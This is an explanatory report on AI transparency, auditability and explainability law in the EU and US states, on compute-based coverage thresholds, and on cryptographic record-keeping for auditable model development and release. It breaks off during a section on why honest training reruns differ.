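# AI transparency laws and how to build auditable model development and release

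## What transparency, auditability and explainability mean in AI law

AI transparency laws require companies that develop or use AI to disclose how they built and tested a system, what it is for, and what has gone wrong with it. The European Union has the broadest such law, the AI Act of 2024. Several US states, California first among them, have narrower laws for the most powerful models, and older data protection law covers automated decisions about individuals. Transparency, auditability and explainability are different properties, and a company can have one without the others, although writers on these laws often use the terms interchangeably.

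### One release, four audiences

Suppose a company has finished a large language model and plans to release it next week. Anyone will be able to chat with it, and other businesses will be able to build it into their products. One of those businesses is making a tool that ranks job applicants.

Four audiences want different information. The public, including journalists and academic researchers, wants to know what the model can do and what dangers the company found in its tests. Regulators want the evidence behind the company's answers, including much that it would never publish. The business making the ranking tool needs to know where the model performs badly, because its customers will hold it responsible. An applicant whom the tool ranks last wants to know why, and how to contest the result.

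In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended giving information to those who can best use it. They thought this often means publishing it, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms before thinly staffed agencies do. They accepted that some material should go only to a government body or a certified auditor.

A transparency obligation is a legal duty to give information about an AI system. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards agency's voluntary guide to AI risk, defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. The EU uses the term more broadly. In the Council of the EU's text of the AI Act, Recital 27 includes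 traceability and explainability in transparency, along with telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, telling those who use the system in their work what it can and cannot do, and telling affected people their rights.

Auditability means having records and access good enough for an outsider to check a developer's claims. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, treat it as part of accountability and describe it as what "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out more exacting conditions. The paper concerns agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), but its conditions also apply to the example. Suppose the company announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An outsider can check this only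 if the company has specified beforehand which requests the model must refuse, which version and products the claim covers, which records count and who writes them, and what result would show the claim to be false. The outsider must also be able to obtain the records. So far, the paper supports these conditions only by argument; it describes a trial of the method but reports no results.

Explainability is the ability to say why a system produced a particular output, in terms its audience can use. NIST distinguishes explainability, which answers "how" the system reached a decision, from interpretability, which answers "why", but the rejected applicant needs both. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes explanations of how an organisation governs its system from explanations of what happened in one decision. The applicant wants the second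 kind, in plain language, and it has to be true. A language model can write a fluent reason for any ranking, whether or not that reason affected the ranking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore requires more than a plausible explanation. Under its standard, an explanation must contain enough information for someone to verify it and to object.

A company can easily have one of these properties without the others. The company could publish a 200-page safety report and still fail an audit because its engineers never recorded which version of the model they had tested. It could also keep perfect records, show them to a regulator in confidence and publish nothing, making it auditable but not transparent to the public. There are good reasons for not publishing. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a university that uses an algorithm to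 detect cheating in exams, where a student who knows how the algorithm works may find a way around it.

A system can also be explainable without being transparent or auditable. If a hiring tool gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, every ranking can be explained, even if the tool's maker publishes nothing and deletes the results each night. With a large neural network, the reverse may be true. Its developer can release the model, the data and the test records so that anyone can repeat the ranking, yet it may still be impossible to say why one applicant ranked below another. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), auditability still allows formal oversight and remedies where transparency and explainability are lacking, although both contribute critically to effective auditability.

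The party that legally owes an explanation is often not the one that built the model. Under EU data protection law, the duty falls on the organisation that decides how to use the personal data, and under the AI Act's right to an explanation, on the deployer, the party using the system, as Cutter's *Explain Yourself* sets out. In the example, that is the employer, who depends on the toolmaker for the facts. The toolmaker in turn depends on the company that trained the model.

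### What each stage leaves behind

The evidence for all of this comes from the development and release pipeline, which runs from collecting data to updating a model already in use. Each stage produces its own evidence, which is available later only if someone keeps it.

| Stage | Evidence it can leave | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sources, dates, sampling method, licences and consents, a copy of the raw data | Whether the company had a right to the data, and whom the data leave out |
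| Training | Code, settings, computing power used, an identifier for each saved version | Whether the released model is the one in the documents |
| Testing | Test questions, scores, number of runs, terms agreed with outside testers | Whether the published results are complete and repeatable |
| Approval | Risk assessment, the decision, who took it, any objections | Whether the company followed its own rules |
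| Release | Public report, terms of use, instructions for business customers | Whether public statements match internal records |
| Operation | Logs, complaints, incident records | What the system did in a disputed case |
| Updates | Change notes, fresh test results | Whether earlier claims still hold |

Some of this evidence is easy to lose. If a team cleans a dataset and discards the original, a later audit cannot establish what the cleaning removed. Each update also makes earlier test results out of date. The evidence is often spread across several organisations. NIST observes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that people working on one part of the process often cannot see the rest. In the hiring example, the model's developer holds the training records and the employer holds the rankings, so an investigator would need both.

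### From voluntary documents to binding law

Data protection law came before AI-specific law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, so it covers AI systems that process such data. It was not written to regulate models as such, and engineers at the time had no standard way to document a dataset or a model.

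Researchers, many of them at technology companies, tried to supply one. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions about why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and how it will be distributed and maintained. The list includes whether the people in the data consented and whether they can withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and advised against automating the work, partly to make a dataset's creators think while they could still change their plans.

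*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model card, a record of one or two pages that gives a model's developer, date and version, its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its test results broken down by group. The breakdown matters because averages can hide high error rates in particular groups. In one sample card, for a system that detects smiles in photographs, "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. Another card compared the first and fifth versions of a tool that scores comments for toxicity. The first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the developers had largely corrected this by the fifth, so a card for the first version would have misled anyone using the fifth.

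Datasheets and model cards offered transparency but not auditability, because neither was meant to prove that its information was accurate. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets do not verify what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggested outside audits as a complement. They also allowed for companies that would not fully describe their training data, and the training data for their own toxicity example was proprietary. Both documents have lasted, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registers without a datasheet.

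Governments at first mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. In 2024 the EU instead chose binding rules (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*), and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August of that year.

California came close to enacting a binding law of a different kind the same summer. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to be able to switch their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

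Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that this could create a "false sense of security". He still thought there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he said its rules had to rest on evidence. That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the work that became the California Report.

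### The "trust but verify" argument

The report, published in June 2025, starts from a problem that an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called the evidence dilemma. AI changes faster than researchers can study it. If a government acts early, on limited evidence, it may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and these can be hard to remove. Waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm, perhaps until it is too late to prevent it.

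Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their data, safety practices, security and testing. The law would protect outside researchers who test models and employees who report dangers, and a reporting system would collect cases of actual harm. Lawmakers could then use this evidence to decide on stricter rules. Much of this information was undisclosed in 2024, when an index of major developers' openness gave average scores of 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

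The slogan includes "trust" because developers know their models best. The case for "verify" comes from industries that misled the public about what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with considerable accuracy from the 1970s on, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosure alone would not have been enough in either industry, because a company can distort evidence that is already public, so independent checks are also needed. They said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

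These histories support independent checking more strongly than they support starting with disclosure. In the report's own examples of successful regulation (pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts), the government told companies what to do as well as what to reveal. Some critics fear "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces change. Bommasani and colleagues answered that governments should plan how they will use what they learn. Such planning matters because the evidence dilemma persists if information accumulates and nobody acts on it.

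Others object that disclosure can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and that in the United States a duty to publish may amount to compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues thought most of these conflicts were still some way off, because AI companies disclosed so little that they could reveal much more with almost no downside, starting with what their competitors already knew.

California's legislature acted on the argument by passing Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called the bill much narrower than SB 1047. Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they remain largely free to choose their own safety methods. They can use a model card, or the longer system card that many developers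 now publish, as the required report, so a voluntary format from 2018 has become a way to comply with the law. The new law imposes lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, but it still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which is close to the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised.

Legislators weakened SB 53's verification provisions the most before passing it. In response to opposition, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept protection for whistleblowers and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described SB 53 as a critical first step and said that California still needed to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

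A developer releasing a model today may have to deal with several laws at once:

- The GDPR governs the use of personal data, including in automated decisions about people.
- The EU AI Act sets duties for those who supply and use AI systems and models, according to risk; the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026.
- California's SB 53 covers safety disclosures and incident reports for the most powerful models, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.
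- California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.
- Other state laws deal with AI output, among them a California law on watermarks and a Utah law under which some chatbots must identify themselves as artificial.
- China and South Korea have their own rules for AI.

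## Working out which laws cover a model

A company's duties when it releases a language model depend on six facts: the type of model or system, the computing power used to train it, the company's size, where the company will offer the model, whether the company is a provider or a deployer, and whether the model is new or a modified version of an older one. The EU and the US states rely on similar facts but set different thresholds, so a model can fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but outside California's safety law.

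### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A model is the trained network. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chat app or a tool that ranks job applicants. One release can fall under both sets of rules.

The main category for models is the general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks competently and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators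 and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use. Ranking job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, regardless of the size of the underlying model. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, can also be high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 narrowed that category. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used only to improve convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

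California's SB 53 covers models based on their characteristics, regardless of how they are used. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law's "foundation model" in much the same terms as the EU's general-purpose model, with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" only when its training takes more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions in the California and New York laws, so all three states use the same threshold.

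### Counting the operations

The EU's corresponding threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

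Engineers usually estimate the computing for the main training run with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters count.

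Suppose the company's model has 200 billion active parameters and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is more than twice the EU line and less than a quarter of the American one. If the company then spends another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26 and the model is over both lines.

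The American result therefore depends on later training, which also counts toward the threshold. A developer cannot stay under it by stopping the count when the first phase of training ends. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and Orrick reads California's law the same way.

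It is less clear whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts toward a model's training total. Developers often have a large model write training text for a smaller one, which can make the smaller model far more capable than its own training run would suggest. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts this computing. The Illinois definition does not mention it. The word "include" in that definition may leave room for it, but a developer could argue that the computing belongs to the larger model.

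The formula also gives poor estimates for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into producing attempts, some of which never change the model. The company instead needs to measure which chips it ran, for how long and at what rate. These measurements have to be accurate because the model in the example is only 4% over the American threshold. If the engineers had overcounted the reinforcement learning by 6%, the true total would be under the threshold and the model would not count as a frontier model.

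A developer should do this calculation when it sets its training budget. In the example, the model passes the EU threshold about 42% of the way through the first phase of training, but passes the American threshold only when the reinforcement learning is 95% complete. The Illinois act covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, so a company that plans to cross the American threshold should not assume that its duties begin only when the model crosses it, in the last few days of the run.

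### Revenue and location

Crossing the 10^26 threshold makes a company a frontier developer in the US states, but most of the heavier duties apply only to a large frontier developer, which has more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company must provide a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. In Illinois, the transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. A large developer must also provide a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and in Illinois it must pay for an independent audit every year.

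The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. A laboratory with $50 million in sales is therefore large if it belongs to a group with $10 billion. An independent laboratory with $400 million falls below the threshold, whatever its model can do. California's legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

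The AI Act's rules for models have no revenue threshold, but a company's size affects how hard it is to comply. The Omnibus extended several concessions for small businesses, including simpler templates for technical documentation and lower caps on fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

Which laws apply depends more on where a company offers its model than on where the company is based. The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere that places a model on the EU market. From January 2027, Illinois will require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is research or evaluation, so a company can give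 outside testers early access without triggering the duties that come with release. A chat app that anyone can open online will normally be available in the EU and all three states from the day it launches.

### Provider or deployer

EU law assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hiring example, the company that trained the language model is the provider of both a general-purpose model and a system, its own chat app. The toolmaker is the provider of a high-risk system. The employer, which only uses the tool, is the deployer and has lighter duties than the toolmaker.

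These roles can change without anyone writing code. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the employer pastes applications into the general chat app and asks for a shortlist, instead of buying the ranking tool. The app's maker did not intend it for hiring, so the employer has given it that purpose and may have to do the documentation and testing that the toolmaker would have done.

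A company's role also determines who supervises it. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems that run on a model from the same provider, such as the chat app. National authorities supervise the toolmaker, whose system runs on someone else's model. The American frontier laws have no equivalent of the deployer, so an employer that only uses a model has no duties under them.

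### Modified and open models

A business that adapts an AI model does not always become a provider under EU law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

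Few businesses will come close to the limit. The toolmaker would need about 3.5 × 10^25 operations to pass it with the model in the example. Fine-tuning that model on a billion tokens of job applications would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 1/87,000 of the compute used in the original training.

The Illinois act is harder to apply to a company that modifies another company's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The addition is 22% of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the EU's guidelines. The Illinois definition adds the original run to the changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without specifying that one developer must have done both. On a literal reading, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the second company now has a frontier model. But the act defines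 a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which suggests that the company must have used that much itself.

When a developer updates its own model, the state laws require a new transparency report if the model is "substantially modified". Illinois largely lets the developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, but the developer's safety framework must explain how it decides. An outsider can at least compare the published criterion with what the company did at its next update.

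The EU exempts providers of openly published models from some duties. A provider need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the weights (the trained parameters) and a description of the architecture are public. Under the guidelines, a provider that charges for the model or restricts it to research does not qualify. An open provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models above the systemic-risk line, so the company in the example could not use it. The Illinois act has no such exemption, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification.

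### When each duty starts

The EU's dates moved in July 2026, when the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It also added work. It banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and it allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. Machinery makers gained from it, since fewer of the Act's high-risk duties now apply to their products. These were the dates as of early December 2026:

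| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Enforcement of the model rules by the AI Office; duties to disclose chatbots and label AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, as amended | Machine-readable marks for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026; the new bans |
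| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Duties for frontier developers |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois act | Disclosure statements, transparency reports and incident reports |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act, as amended | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois act | Safety frameworks and yearly independent audits for large developers |
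| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act, as amended | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois act | The state's first yearly report on incidents |
| 2 August 2030 | EU AI Act, as amended | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system that is on the market before the December 2027 date falls under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A company that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes to it could sell it for years without the documentation that a rival launching in January 2028 would need.

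Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the act's section on transparency reports gives no later date. Large developers' reports must therefore summarise the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. Most will already have one because California requires it.

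### Whether 10^26 is still the right line

The American compute threshold predates all three state laws. It matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less compute than the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and relays a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the state of the art.

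Much of the American regime does not apply to models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Under the Illinois act, a developer need not publish a transparency report for such a model or cover it in its safety framework. If the model is involved in a serious incident, the developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a single model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But that status brings few duties for the company's other models. In the EU, any of those that used more than 10^25 operations would still face the systemic-risk rules.

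Better training methods will widen the gap. Nesov roughly estimates that methods new in 2026 achieve the same results with about a third of the computing. If so, a developer could now match a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations without exceeding the legal threshold of 10^26, and each further improvement would allow a more capable model to be trained within that threshold.

One remedy is to base coverage on a company's finances. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A bill in Congress also has spending tests. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, combines spending and compute tests. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and have trained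 at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Spending tests continue to cover a developer that spends heavily, however efficient its training becomes. They can miss a small company that produces a dangerous model cheaply, a possibility acknowledged in SB 53's own findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Revenue tests can miss such a company too, as well as a developer that spends heavily for years before it sells much.

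A capability test would target the danger itself, but a developer can run one only after training at least part of the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. There is also no agreed measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories base shared limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which accounted for more than three quarters of the computing in the example above.

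Keeping a simple numerical threshold lets a company work out in advance whether the law covers it. California's criteria for revising its definitions, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Reason Foundation adds that developers will struggle if five or ten more states each invent a definition. A threshold based on computing power is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Nesov first estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, then concluded after Kaplan's disclosure that several were probably below 10^26. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company has must still guess how long they ran, how efficiently, and at what numerical precision.

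A compute threshold therefore works better as a first filter than as the whole test. The EU already uses it that way, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The American laws have no such correction, and lowering their threshold to 10^25 would only postpone the problem. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further and recommends baseline standards for all AI companies.

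Any change to California's definition of a covered developer will need a new statute. SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, public comments on it closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures.

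## Keeping records that an outsider can check

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. It doesn't specify how to date or sign them, and a typed date is easy to change. An auditor who arrives two years later needs records that identify each dataset, training run and model exactly, and that nobody could have changed without being detected. Developers can make such records with cryptographic tools that software companies already use to protect their code.

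### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte number. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today, and an auditor who is shown the document in two years can confirm that it has not changed.

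A hash does not show who made it, so the company also needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of linked keys. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. The file may still contain false statements, and anyone who steals the private key can sign files as the company.

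An append-only log is a list that people can add to but cannot edit. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. A company that controls the whole log could still alter entry 500 and recalculate everything after it. To make this detectable, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or a regulator. Any later change to the older entries will then conflict with the outsider's hash.

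A Merkle tree condenses a large set of files into one hash, called the root. The company hashes every file, arranges the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only the root remains. Changing any file changes the root.

Suppose a dataset has 2^20 files, or 1,048,576. Each round halves the number of hashes, so the company reaches the root after 20 rounds. To prove later that one file was in the set, it hands over the file, the file's position and, for each round, the other hash in the pair. The checker hashes the file, combines the result with the first of these hashes, and continues up the tree. If the twentieth result equals the recorded root, the file was in the set. The proof is very small:

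20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A list of all the file hashes would take about 34 million bytes. Doubling the dataset would add only one more hash to the proof, and the checker never sees the other files.

Proving that a file is absent from the dataset is harder. The company can do it by sorting the hashes before building the tree, then showing two neighbouring hashes that the missing file's hash would have to fall between. This rules out only an exact copy, so a novelist's book could still be in the dataset with one line break moved.

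### From dataset to release

An auditable pipeline uses these tools to link each stage to the one before it:

dataset → training run → checkpoint → test result → approval → released weights

The chain of records begins before training, when the team stores a read-only copy of the dataset, builds a Merkle tree over it and records the root, sources and licences. Cleaning produces a new dataset with a new root, so its record should also contain the original dataset's root and the exact version of the cleaning code. If the cleaning removed every document in Welsh, an auditor can then find the step that did it.

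Each training run needs a record that software creates when the run starts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a model's weights: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. The record should identify all of these, by hash where possible. It should also include every restart and manual change, because engineers often intervene in a long run, for example by lowering the learning rate after a sudden rise in errors.

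During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. The record for each checkpoint holds its hash, the run that made it, the step number and any earlier checkpoint the run started from. Storage is a constraint. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes 400 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would take 400 terabytes. The company can delete most of them and keep their hashes, but it needs to keep the full weights of any checkpoint it tested or released, and of enough others for an auditor to rerun parts of training.

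A test result should include the hash of the checkpoint that produced it. The testing program should calculate this hash from the weights it has just loaded, because a label such as "final-v2" can end up on the wrong file. The record also needs the test questions, the instructions given to the model, the settings and the number of attempts. It should include runs the team discarded, because otherwise the company could run a test ten times and keep only the best score.

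The person who approves the release then signs a statement naming the checkpoint's hash and the test records they relied on. The company also signs the weights it releases. These often differ from the weights it tested, because companies compress models to make them cheaper to run. Compression changes the hash and somewhat changes the model's behaviour, so the company needs to record the compression separately and repeat the important tests on the compressed version.

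### Formats and tools

If a company kept all these records in its own format, outsiders would need new software to read them. Several public formats exist, each covering part of the chain.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for these lists, has separate profiles for AI and datasets. The AI profile covers a model's use in an application, its limitations, training methods, data handling and energy consumption, according to SPDX's notes on the format. The dataset profile covers size, collection and preparation. SPDX's *Dataset* requires every dataset to link to a "concluded" licence, the one the record's author judged to apply, which may differ from the licence the dataset's publisher declared.

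CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has a similar scope. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines its current version, which can list machine learning models as well as software, hardware and known vulnerabilities. A CycloneDX record can also include a model card. OWASP published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) in March 2026.

SLSA is a specification for protecting software from tampering while people write and build it. Its build provenance is a record that identifies the output by hash and lists the system that built it, the instructions and the inputs. A training run also turns inputs (data and code) into an output (weights), so a team can use the same format. The team will find the higher SLSA levels harder to meet. They require a build system that the people ordering the build cannot interfere with, and researchers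 who log in to a training cluster and restart jobs by hand can interfere with almost everything.

OpenSSF Model Signing covers the release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software hashes every file belonging to a model, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model does not change. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing library, says the library is meant to let users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one the developers created.

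| Format | Version | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | 3.0.1; 3.1 in testing since January 2026 | Facts about a model, dataset or build, and the links between them |
| CycloneDX | 1.7, an Ecma standard since December 2025 | An inventory of a product's parts, including models |
| SLSA | 1.2, released November 2025 | How a build system made a file, and how the source code changed |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Signing library 1.1.1 as of May 2026 | Hashes of a model's files and the signer's identity |

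None of these formats covers the whole chain. A bill of materials contains whatever its author enters, true or false. A model signature gives strong evidence about the files but no information about how the company trained the model. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources and hardware to the signed list, working with CoSAI, the industry group that published *Signing ML Artifacts: Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records* (2025). For now, developers have to connect the formats themselves by using the same hashes in all of them.

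### The gap between recorded data and used data

Suppose the company records a licensed dataset, then trains the model on that dataset plus a million pirated books. Every hash will match and every signature will be valid. The records prove that the licensed dataset existed and has not changed, but they cannot prove that the company trained on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

More records of the same kind do not help, because the company writes them all. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, points out that without an independent witness, a trainer can invent a consistent set of records for computations that never happened.

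An outsider can check whether the finished model performs as well as its declared training would suggest, or look for traces of marked data. *OVIG* (2026) notes that these checks do not by themselves establish that the developer followed the training process it declared.

The obvious remedy is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. It turns out to be surprisingly difficult.

### Why honest reruns differ

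Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

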